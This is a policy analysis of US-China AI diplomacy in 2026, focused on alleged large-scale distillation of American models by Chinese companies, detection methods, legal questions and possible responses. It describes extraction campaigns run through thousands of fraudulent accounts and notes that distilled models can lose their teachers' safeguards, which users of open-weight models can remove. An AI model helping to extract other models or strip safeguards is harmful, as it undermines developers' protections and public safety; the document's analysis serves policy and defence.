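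If Bessent wants government experts to compare tests with their Chinese counterparts, he will probably also need help from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI. Commerce also runs the chip controls, which China resents, and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Lutnick over chip restrictions, although he played them down after the summit.

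China has a similar problem. Asia Society finds that several ministries, the security services and a network of technical institutes share responsibility for AI risk, but none has clear power to evaluate frontier models. So it isn't obvious whom CAISI's testers should meet in Beijing.

A technical working group under Bessent and He could combine the authority of the trade talks with the specialists those talks lack. The Board of Trade already has a similar group for agriculture, which plans to hold its first meeting soon, according to Ng. The September announcements on AI mention no equivalent. In July, Asia Society expected that a working arrangement on AI would take at least one to two years to build and would probably begin with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nothing since then suggests that it will take less time.

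### Did pressure derail the talks?

Washington took or threatened several measures on AI during 2026, and a meeting with China followed or accompanied each of them.

| US move | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| April: memo on distillation | Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| June: export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 model | New York, 20 September | First session of the dialogue |
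| July: threat of sanctions on Chinese AI companies | New York, 20 September | First session of the dialogue |
| September: advisory on distillation | Washington, the same month | A named dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 November: tighter limits on AI chips and remote access | Shenzhen, 19 November | Undefined guardrails; disputed scope of a military understanding; no confirmed session |

All of these meetings took place. That is good evidence against the claim that any new American restriction will end the talks. It is much weaker evidence of how far Washington could go without ending them, because most of the moves were mild or had another target.

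The June order barred foreign nationals in general from using a model made by Anthropic, an American company, on the grounds that adversaries might get past the model's safeguards. That included Chinese users, but Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-owned companies. The memo and the advisory were warnings, and the July measure was a threat. Of the five, the November rule did the most to cut Chinese companies off from something they were using. The table therefore contains about one real test of heavy pressure, and its result came after only three days.

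Those three days were also a bad time for China to retaliate. Xi was hosting in Shenzhen and wanted to show that Beijing could maintain good relations with Washington during a major regional summit. Ng reports that he met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Cancelling the meeting over a chip rule would have spoiled his own event. His ministries protested and threatened countermeasures instead.

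At the other summits, Trump and Xi also had tariffs, farm purchases and Iran to discuss, and they would probably have met in Beijing and Washington even if AI had never come up. Those meetings are therefore evidence about the whole relationship, and only indirectly about AI. Sessions between officials responsible for AI would be a better measure. There has been one since May, and neither government has confirmed the session due in the month of the heaviest pressure. The chip rule may have prevented that session, but so might a crowded summit or a lack of staff.

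Four meetings are also too few to rule out a substantial risk that pressure will stop a meeting. Suppose each round of pressure had a one-in-five chance of preventing the next meeting, and that these chances were independent. The probability that all four meetings would still take place is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. That result could make pressure look harmless, even though a government that kept applying it would soon lose a meeting.

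Earlier summits add a little evidence that chip controls need not stop talks. The Biden administration introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, a month before the Bali summit that revived the climate talks. It tightened them in October 2023, a month before the Woodside agreement to open talks on AI. The suspensions of 2022 and 2024 were both over Taiwan. Chip controls seem to provoke protests and countermeasures, while disputes over Taiwan are more likely to close a channel. In Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations.

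As with the 2026 cases, nobody can observe what the two governments would have agreed on without the restrictions. Chinese officials might have accepted a working group on testing, or written down the understanding on military AI. They might also have been less interested in talking, as Bessent's remark about the American lead implies. These cases don't clearly support McGuire's theory that pressure eventually produces concessions, because China had wanted an AI dialogue long before these measures, and neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits what China can build.

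The thin results may have little to do with pressure. Trump opposes strong regulation of AI and did not discuss what minimum guardrails would mean. The Treasury has few experts, and the Chinese government has published no agenda of its own. Any of these could have kept the agreements vague even if Washington had imposed no restrictions.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By then Beijing will have had a month to decide on the countermeasures it threatened, and Xi will no longer be the host. But he will still want to settle the future of the tariff truce, so his attendance would reveal little about how the chip rule affected AI talks. The two governments would give better evidence by naming the people who will run the incident channel, or by sending their model testers to meet each other.

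## Model distillation: what it is, what is alleged and how strong the evidence is

The April memo and the September advisory, two of the American moves that came before meetings with China in 2026, both concerned distillation. American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones and call this theft. How much the complaint matters in talks depends on how far Chinese models rely on distillation, whether it is illegal, and whether Beijing is involved.

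### How distillation works

A developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning (the written steps leading to a solution), because the student can then learn the method as well as the result.

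Google researchers developed an earlier version of distillation in 2015, in which the student copied the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. Companies do not show customers those probabilities, as Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the American open model Olmo, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. What people now call distillation is mostly a way of making training data.

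A developer without a teacher model can pay experts to solve problems and write out their reasoning. American data companies earn billions of dollars from this work, according to Beren (2026) in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren works for Zyphra, an AI company that also distils models. The other main option is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This uses a lot of compute and starts slowly if the model can hardly solve any of the problems. Training on a teacher's worked answers gets the student past that stage with less compute.

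Small amounts of data can have a large effect. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that training a small model on a teacher's solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems improved its results on a test of school mathematics by 10 to 15 percent. But a student with too few parameters cannot learn everything its teacher can do. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent after learning from R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

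DeepSeek made those students from its own model, which is an ordinary use of the technique. Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models are also distilled from larger ones, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, adds that academics often distil commercial models and that companies mostly accept this if the result will not compete with them. The dispute with China is about permission and scale. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, praised "legitimate AI distillation" in July while condemning the large-scale, covert kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

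Distillation also raises a safety problem, because a student model can learn a teacher model's skills without its safeguards. If the training questions are all about programming, for example, the training data won't include the teacher's refusals to help with a weapon. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but users can remove them if the model is open-weight.

### The allegations

American suspicions go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The main accusations date from 2026.

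| Date | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, in a letter to a House committee on China | DeepSeek | Continuing attempts to distil models from OpenAI and other US companies |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 23 April | White House, in the memo NSTM-4 | Foreign entities, mainly in China | "Industrial-scale" campaigns against US models |
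| July | Kratsios and Bessent | Moonshot AI; Chinese developers in general | Copying Anthropic's Fable 5; "watermarks" of US models in many Chinese ones |
| 8 September | FBI, National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Systematic extraction since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" |

OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from any company. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000. MiniMax mostly sought programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek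 sought, among other things, to have Claude grade answers and to find ways of answering politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.

The September advisory went further and listed the American models that each company had allegedly used. The agencies accused DeepSeek of running distillation campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and said that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026 (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They also said that DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3 (CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

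Toner says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns in early 2026, and a company can see who opens accounts with it and what they ask. But outsiders cannot inspect those records, and all three companies would benefit if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors. The records also don't show what a customer did with the answers afterwards, so investigators have to examine the Chinese models to find out.

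### Looking for traces in the models

Bessent suggested in July that someone had done this, telling Fox Business, "We are finding watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese ones, according to Asia Times. A text watermark is a slight, hidden preference for some words over others, which its owner can detect statistically. *TextSeal* reports putting three kinds of watermark into a teacher's answers and later finding traces of all three in the student, so what Bessent described is technically possible. But other researchers cannot test his claim unless they know which models were watermarked and how investigators looked for the watermarks.

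Bessent may also have meant something looser. Some Chinese models have identified themselves to users as Claude. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains this as a by-product of training on Claude's answers. This is suggestive, but the internet now contains a lot of text generated by American models, and a developer could pick some of it up without opening an account with Anthropic.

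Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed a test that needs no watermark. One of the researchers works at OpenAI and most of the others at the University of California, Berkeley. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well the suspect model predicts each one. They then make the same measurement on an earlier version of the suspect model and subtract:

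score = prediction error of the earlier version − prediction error of the later version

Suppose the error on one teacher's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.8 between the two versions, while the error on another's falls only from 1.2 to 1.1. The scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the first is more likely to be the teacher. The subtraction matters because some teachers produce text that any model can easily predict.

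The researchers tested this on 19 students they had distilled themselves, with four possible teachers for each, so guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The method was right almost every time when it included the comparison to an earlier version. A simple measure of prediction error without that comparison never picked the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers they had used.

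Rawat and colleagues then applied the test to models already on the market. The most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek's R1, which suggests that Chinese companies also distill each other's models. The method assumes that a student had at most one teacher among the candidates and that distillation was the last stage of training. It would be less reliable for Kimi K3 if Moonshot really used 18 American models. It could also wrongly identify another student of the same teacher as the teacher. For now, the strongest evidence about particular Chinese models comes from records that the accusers hold.

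### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The American agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. Most independent specialists think this claim is too strong. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so closely. Beren thinks losing access to American models would not greatly hamper them. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than technology giants with plenty of their own data.

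Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying the benefit of distillation. It tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. The reduction can be far larger on a single test, and was a hundredfold or more in one mathematics comparison. But Epoch thinks such results exaggerate the general benefit, partly because developers can tune a distilled model to do well on particular tests.

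Leading American companies have about ten times as much compute as some of their Chinese rivals. If distillation made one of those rivals' compute go three to five times as far, the company would perform as if it had 30 to 50 percent of the American amount instead of 10 percent. That would help it a great deal but still leave it behind. American companies distil their own models too, so distillation may narrow the gap by less than this.

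The estimates for individual companies differ much more. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model meaningfully. By comparison, Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data is most useful. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely affect its next model.

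On the same assumptions, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, so this amount can matter in some cases. But those smaller models were learning to reason from a much stronger model, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model of its own and would have gained far less from a few billion tokens. The estimate covers only the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic detected, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using several other companies' models as well.

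Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn mainly from its own attempts and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued, by contrast, that Chinese companies were using American models during reinforcement learning and that this was becoming more important. Anthropic's report that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers gives his argument some support. Lambert replies that the numbers were very small and that the strongest models cost too much to use this way.

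DeepSeek also showed with an early version of R1 that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher model, although the results were a little odd and the training was less efficient. Beren thinks Chinese companies could also hire Chinese experts to write training data, and that they distil from other models mainly because it is much cheaper.

Kimi K3 is the hardest case to judge. Kratsios and other officials said Moonshot had copied Fable 5, but K3 had quickly overtaken that model on a coding leaderboard. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the company behind the leaderboard, said K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by distilling American ones, according to The Information. Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have affected K3 much. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent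 Chinese models had learned from GPT. The agencies' claim could still be true, since Moonshot may have queried Fable 5 late in K3's development with little benefit to K3.

Despite K3's leaderboard result, testers from the British and American governments jointly found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, Axios reports. One explanation for such gaps, from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), is that models that learn by imitation tend to do badly on long tasks, where they have to recover from their own mistakes, even if they score well on short tests. But Moonshot might simply have put less effort into cyber abilities.

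Bessent said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Lambert disagrees that distillation rules this out. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which he thinks learned a lot from the larger Claude Opus, was for a time the company's best model. A student model with good data and further training can overtake its teacher, though Lambert thinks Chinese models are unlikely to do so.

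Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a good deal of time and computing power, especially smaller ones and those entering fields where American models are far ahead. If it stopped, they would probably fall somewhat further behind, but no estimate supports a collapse in their progress.

### Theft or breach of contract

The clearest legal objection is that Chinese companies broke their contracts. Toner says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic concluded that the campaigns violated their terms of service. American companies have for years banned the use of their models to train competitors, but Lambert notes that none has taken action against smaller developers who did it. A company can respond to a breach of contract by closing the account or suing for damages, but damages would be hard to collect from a company in China.

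Copyright offers less help. An American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. A model's answers therefore have little protection unless a person contributed to them creatively, and AI companies commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. A copyright claim would also be awkward for American developers, because authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

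Trade secret law is more promising but untested on distillation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that a company sells to any customer are hard to describe as secret, but the hidden reasoning behind them is a better candidate because companies deliberately withhold it. Toner suggests that distillation might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

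The same law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. A Chinese company could say it had done that. The American company would answer that its rival had opened accounts under false pretences, and the law lists misrepresentation among improper means. A court could accept either argument, depending on what the Chinese company took and how.

According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may be a more direct fit because of the fraudulent accounts. A prosecutor would not have to show that the answers were secret, but would have trouble arresting anyone in China. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says both laws are probably inadequate against campaigns on this scale. Some supporters of tougher action want Congress to define distillation as trade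 secret theft or make it a crime, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

"Theft" is therefore a stronger word than current law supports. Opening thousands of fraudulent accounts is dishonest and may be illegal, but it is different from breaking into a company and copying a model's parameters, which would give the thief all the model's abilities at once. Toner considers such a break-in the more serious threat and warns against neglecting it to focus on distillation.

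### What Beijing knew

American officials have been more careful than some news coverage in describing the Chinese government's role. NSTM-4 refers to foreign entities "principally based in China", which includes private companies. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) turned this into an accusation against the country. The September advisory claims only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop's summary, the agencies' view is that Beijing tacitly encouraged the campaigns but did not direct them.

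The agencies base part of their case on the scale of the distillation, arguing that companies could hardly have done so much of it for so long unless it was important to China's industrial policy. The scale is a reason to think the government knew, because Chinese regulators watch leading AI companies closely. But it is weak evidence that the government ordered the distillation, because companies that were short of chips and competing with one another had strong reasons of their own to distil.

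Just Security stresses the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek's models. China's armed forces have signed dozens of contracts for systems that use them, and American officials say the company has willingly supported military and intelligence work. This makes the possible consequences of distillation more serious for the United States, but the contracts don't show that the military told DeepSeek how to develop its models.

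In DeepSeek's case, at least, even the company's leadership may not have been closely involved. Lambert thinks the 150,000 exchanges with Claude were probably the work of a small team that much of the company did not know about. Lambert is guessing from the number of exchanges, and the guess would not explain campaigns as large as MiniMax's.

It is easier to believe that Beijing tolerates the alleged distillation. It denies the accusations but also defends distillation as common practice, and it has shown that it can restrict its AI companies. If it had wanted them to stop, it could probably have reduced the practice a great deal. The public evidence therefore better supports a complaint that China's government has failed to restrain its companies than a charge of state espionage.

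### What the United States can do without China

American companies are the first line of defence against distillation. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some customers more carefully, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably for the same purpose. These measures make distillation harder, but Just Security reports that when Anthropic closed fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. Stricter checks also turn away honest customers.

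More drastically, the September advisory suggests that companies could subtly alter their answers to people they suspect of distilling, without telling them. This might spoil the training data, but The Next Web points out that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. A company could also keep its best model for itself or for selected customers, but it would lose sales.

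Companies can protect themselves better if they know what others have seen. In NSTM-4 the White House promised to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with companies and develop common advice on detection. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that antitrust and privacy law may discourage competitors from cooperating, and recommends that Congress look into this. The State Department has told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

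In July Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales to listed companies. Just Security proposes starting with the list, then punishing the people who ran the campaigns and the services that supplied the accounts, and cutting the developers off from the American financial system only if the campaigns continued. Each step would have clear conditions for lifting it, and the listing would include an exception for AI safety talks.

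The Entity List failed to stop Z.ai, one of the accused companies. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet by the agencies' own account it was extracting billions of tokens from American models a year and a half later. A listing makes it harder to buy chips, which may be a real penalty, but it does little to stop a company from using Claude under another name.

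Some critics want to respond to distillation by tightening chip controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, asked the White House in April to halt exports of advanced chips to China, arguing that companies need the chips to make use of what they extract. Lambert also thinks chip limits would do much more than trying to block distillation, which he considers almost impossible to stop completely. But a company with fewer chips has more reason to distil, because using a teacher model's answers saves compute.

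Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. It would require the Commerce Department to identify and publicly list foreign companies that extract American models and the services that help them get access. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. IAPS supports the bill but thinks its annual assessments, which would end after three years, are too few for such a fast-moving field. The Center for Data Innovation wants the bill changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

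The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In August, PolicySoup's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* still showed it at the committee stage. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The president can already use the Entity List and impose sanctions, so the bill's main effect would be to make officials investigate and name companies that a president might prefer to leave alone.

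## Whether to raise distillation and intellectual property in the talks

Sanctions, company listings and stricter account checks all work without Beijing's help. American officials could also ask the Chinese government to make its companies stop. They publicly accused those companies many times in 2026, but there is little evidence that they raised the complaint with Beijing in the talks.

### What American officials raised in 2026

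The clearest sign that American officials meant to raise distillation with China is a State Department cable of 24 April. In it, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), the department told American diplomats to warn other governments about distillation and said that a separate "demarche request and message" had gone to Beijing. A demarche is a formal protest or request from one government to another. The cable shows that Washington issued an instruction, but it doesn't show whether anyone delivered the message.

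Published accounts of the later meetings don't mention distillation. At the Beijing summit in May, Trump's remarks suggested that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond safety standards, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. After a call with He Lifeng in July, Bessent said he had pressed China on rare earths and farm purchases (Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). The next day he complained about both rare earths and the theft of AI technology (Revell's *Bessent highlights Trump economy, warns China has 'done a lot of kicking'*, 2026), but his account of the call didn't mention the theft.

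In mid-September, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, Bessent told a House committee that distillation was a polite scientific word for stealing and an area where the United States could push back against China. A few days before the New York talks, he said he expected to discuss shared risks and both open and closed models. Curi and Caputo (2026) add in *Scoop* that the agenda included rare earths and would remain flexible. After the meeting, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no further details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting* (2026).

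The published record doesn't show that distillation came up in the AI dialogue or the trade consultation channel. But the agenda was flexible, and Bessent may well have complained about it without a public announcement.

The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) notes that both of the government's main accusations came shortly before summits. Officials may have been preparing a request, or trying to satisfy critics at home without making one. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) suspects that the April memo left out chip controls because a quarrel over chips could have disrupted the Beijing summit.

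### How China has answered

Beijing denies the charge and defends the practice. In April its embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. DeepSeek had earlier said it trained its V3 model on data from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, Dawn reports.

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer in the summer, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In the statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry says the accusations have no evidence or legal basis. It argues that Chinese models came out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. It also says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, though it names none.

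The timing argument has some force for Kimi K3, since Fable 5 probably appeared too late to have influenced it much. But the statement doesn't address the allegation that Chinese companies opened thousands of fraudulent accounts, which could be true even if distillation is common practice.

In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that lets models learn from one another. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The foreign ministry was milder, asking the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and to cooperate more (Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

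Chinese commentators were ruder. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that many described Anthropic's February accusations as "the thief crying thief" (贼喊捉贼). They meant that Anthropic had trained its models on internet data taken without permission and was now complaining that others had taken the models' answers. The business site 36Kr called the accusations a lobbying document. One column on the news site Guancha was more generous and pointed out that Anthropic had also refused some of the US military's demands because it worries about powerful AI in anyone's hands.

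The proverb is a fair criticism. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But Anthropic owes that money to the authors, and the debt doesn't entitle a Chinese company to open accounts under false names.

### Why Washington might ask

A request about distillation would be unusually specific. The September advisory names six companies, and Chinese regulators already watch all the leading ones. Washington would be asking Beijing to give a few firms a few instructions, which is a far simpler request than asking China to slow its AI development.

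Beijing may have its own reasons to agree. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese researchers reach American models through overseas proxies and that the authorities have implicitly tolerated this. More recently, officials told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing flaws that could let Americans monitor them. Anthropic had given them reason to worry by saying it could trace some accounts to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories. Beijing could therefore present a crackdown on proxy accounts as protecting Chinese data, without admitting any theft.

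China would still be giving something up by agreeing to curb distillation, which saves computing power that Chinese companies lack because of American chip controls. Chinese officials would probably ask why they should close one of the ways around the controls while Washington tightens them. They could see the request as a further chip restriction, even if Americans see it as simple law enforcement.

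The second argument for raising distillation is that it affects safety. The State Department cable claimed that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. "Deliberately" is hard to support, because a student model can fail to learn its teacher's refusals by accident. But the danger is real even if the loss is unintended. CTV News reports that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training, so they may not restore the missing refusals.

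This is a good reason to discuss safeguards, but a weaker reason to demand an end to distillation. A model that learned from paid Chinese experts could be just as dangerous as one that learned from Claude. Chinese models have to pass government reviews before release, though the rules don't cover changes users make afterwards. American officials could ask about those reviews without mentioning theft. The two sides could also compare ways of restoring safeguards after distillation, which would help American companies too, since they distil their own models.

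The US could also back a request with sanctions. In July Bessent called distillation "unacceptable" and said "we have the ability to sanction them" (Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models*, 2026). That possibility makes a request harder to ignore than an embassy's protest.

But sanctions could also hurt Americans. Chinese models account for about 60 percent of the tokens that US companies use through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. The Chinese commerce ministry has cited an appeal by nearly 200 American start-ups not to cut off their access. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". Because all this is public, Chinese officials may doubt that Washington would go very far. Bessent has also suggested the milder step of requiring companies that deploy Chinese models to tell their customers (MeriTalk).

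Brookings notes that Triolo, who criticises technology denial, included model theft in his list of possible red lines for the AI dialogue. This suggests that people can raise the subject without wanting to hold China back. He may have meant only the theft of a model's parameters, though, and not distillation.

### Objections to asking

Raising distillation and intellectual property risks turning a safety forum into an exchange of grievances. In Geneva, Chinese complaints about chips took time from technical work, and American complaints about distillation could do the same. Chen and Li quote Chinese experts who warn that mistrust could spread to safety testing.

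Supporters can reply that China will raise its grievances anyway, so the United States gains little by staying silent. The New York talks also went ahead twelve days after the September advisory, but neither side has said whether they discussed the accusations there, so the timing doesn't show that accusations belong on the agenda.

Checking compliance would be harder than requesting it. Suppose, as an illustration, that an American company detects 16 million suspicious exchanges in one year and 4 million in the next. If it catches 80 percent of them in both years, the true number has fallen from 20 million to 5 million. But if it catches only 20 percent in the second year because Chinese companies have learned to hide better, the true number is still 20 million. The company would see the same decline in either case.

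Washington could avoid part of this problem by asking for actions it can observe. For example, Chinese police could shut down named services that resell accounts, and American companies could check whether those services were still operating. New ones might replace them, but the Americans would have specific names to raise at the next meeting.

Some critics object to bargaining over distillation at all. If Washington offers looser chip licences or lower tariffs in return for restraint, it rewards China for stopping something that American officials call theft. Other companies might then conclude that they should start distilling, because stopping earns concessions. Negotiating over the practice also makes it harder for Washington to insist that it is wrong.

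This objection is stronger against offering China concessions than against making the demand. The United States can demand that China restrain its companies and offer only to withhold punishment in return, as it did over hacking in 2015. Governments also often bargain over conduct they condemn. In the trade agreement of January 2020, China promised stronger protection for trade secrets and the United States reduced some of its tariffs. Few people took this as American approval of stealing trade secrets.

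The companies might also be able to solve the problem without diplomacy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios' argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. Some of the alleged methods do look easy to catch. According to the advisory, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

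IAPS considers company defences necessary but not enough, because they impose no penalty on people who open new accounts when their old ones are closed. Uren expects Chinese laboratories to find ways around government countermeasures too, because the technology matters so much to them. On this view, companies and diplomats can only make distillation slower and more expensive, not stop it.

Finally, China could raise counterclaims about chip controls, American companies that distil Chinese models, and the data American companies scraped from the internet. Fudan University has noted that Anthropic's accusation also made the case for chip export controls, so a Chinese negotiator could say that the complaint was about chips from the start.

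Americans have a decent answer to a charge of hypocrisy over distillation, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows it, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's outputs. Scraped data is more awkward, because American companies have trained on other people's work without permission on a vast scale. Instead of asking for a general rule against that, American officials would do better to ask for a rule against false identities and fraudulent accounts, which their companies could follow without much trouble.

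### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Washington has made a similar request about hacking before, and Xi agreed to it. The Obama administration had spent more than a year building pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people who stole trade secrets online and of companies that knowingly benefited. At the end of August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals.

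Xi was due in Washington for a state visit a few weeks later, and sanctions would have spoiled it. He sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's top domestic security official, to Washington in early September to negotiate.

Obama and Xi announced on 25 September that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, to hold ministerial talks twice a year, and to set up a hotline for cases that stalled. The agreement did not restrict spying for national security, which both countries intended to continue, and it included no inspections or penalties. Obama said he would watch whether China kept its word and that he could still use sanctions.

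At first it seemed to work. In *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report, the American security company FireEye tracked break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. It found about 60 active break-ins in a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye gave several other possible reasons. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to do private work. The American charges and a series of public reports had also exposed some of the groups. Those that remained chose their targets more carefully, so FireEye may have missed a larger share of what they did. The agreement may have deepened a decline already under way, but nobody can say by how much.

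By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was breaking its promise. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese hacking for commercial purposes had continued, and in November it said the intrusions had become more frequent and sophisticated. Also in November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men who, it said, worked with China's Ministry of State Security. It accused them of breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems in at least a dozen countries.

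By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less goodwill to protect. Chinese hacking had also moved from the army towards the security ministry, whose methods were harder to detect. The renewed theft may therefore have started earlier than the American findings suggest.

Even on this unflattering account, the agreement was probably worth having. Washington gave up only sanctions it could still impose later, and may have got a year or two with fewer break-ins. A similar promise that reduced distillation for that long could matter more, because AI models improve so quickly.

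### Where the comparison fails

In 2015 the accused were largely soldiers and others working for the Chinese state, so Xi could order many of them to stop. The companies accused of distillation are private, and the September advisory says only that the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. The 2015 wording might not cover that, because a government could argue that knowing about a company's conduct and doing nothing is not "knowingly supporting" it. A new promise would have to commit each government to restrain its companies, which is more intrusive than a promise about the government's own conduct.

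It was also easier for Xi to renounce hacking, because China had always denied stealing trade secrets through cyberattacks and could promise not to without changing its public position. China now defends distillation as normal and would look foolish if it promised to ban it. An agreement on fraudulent accounts would avoid this problem, although companies might then distil through accounts that broke no rule.

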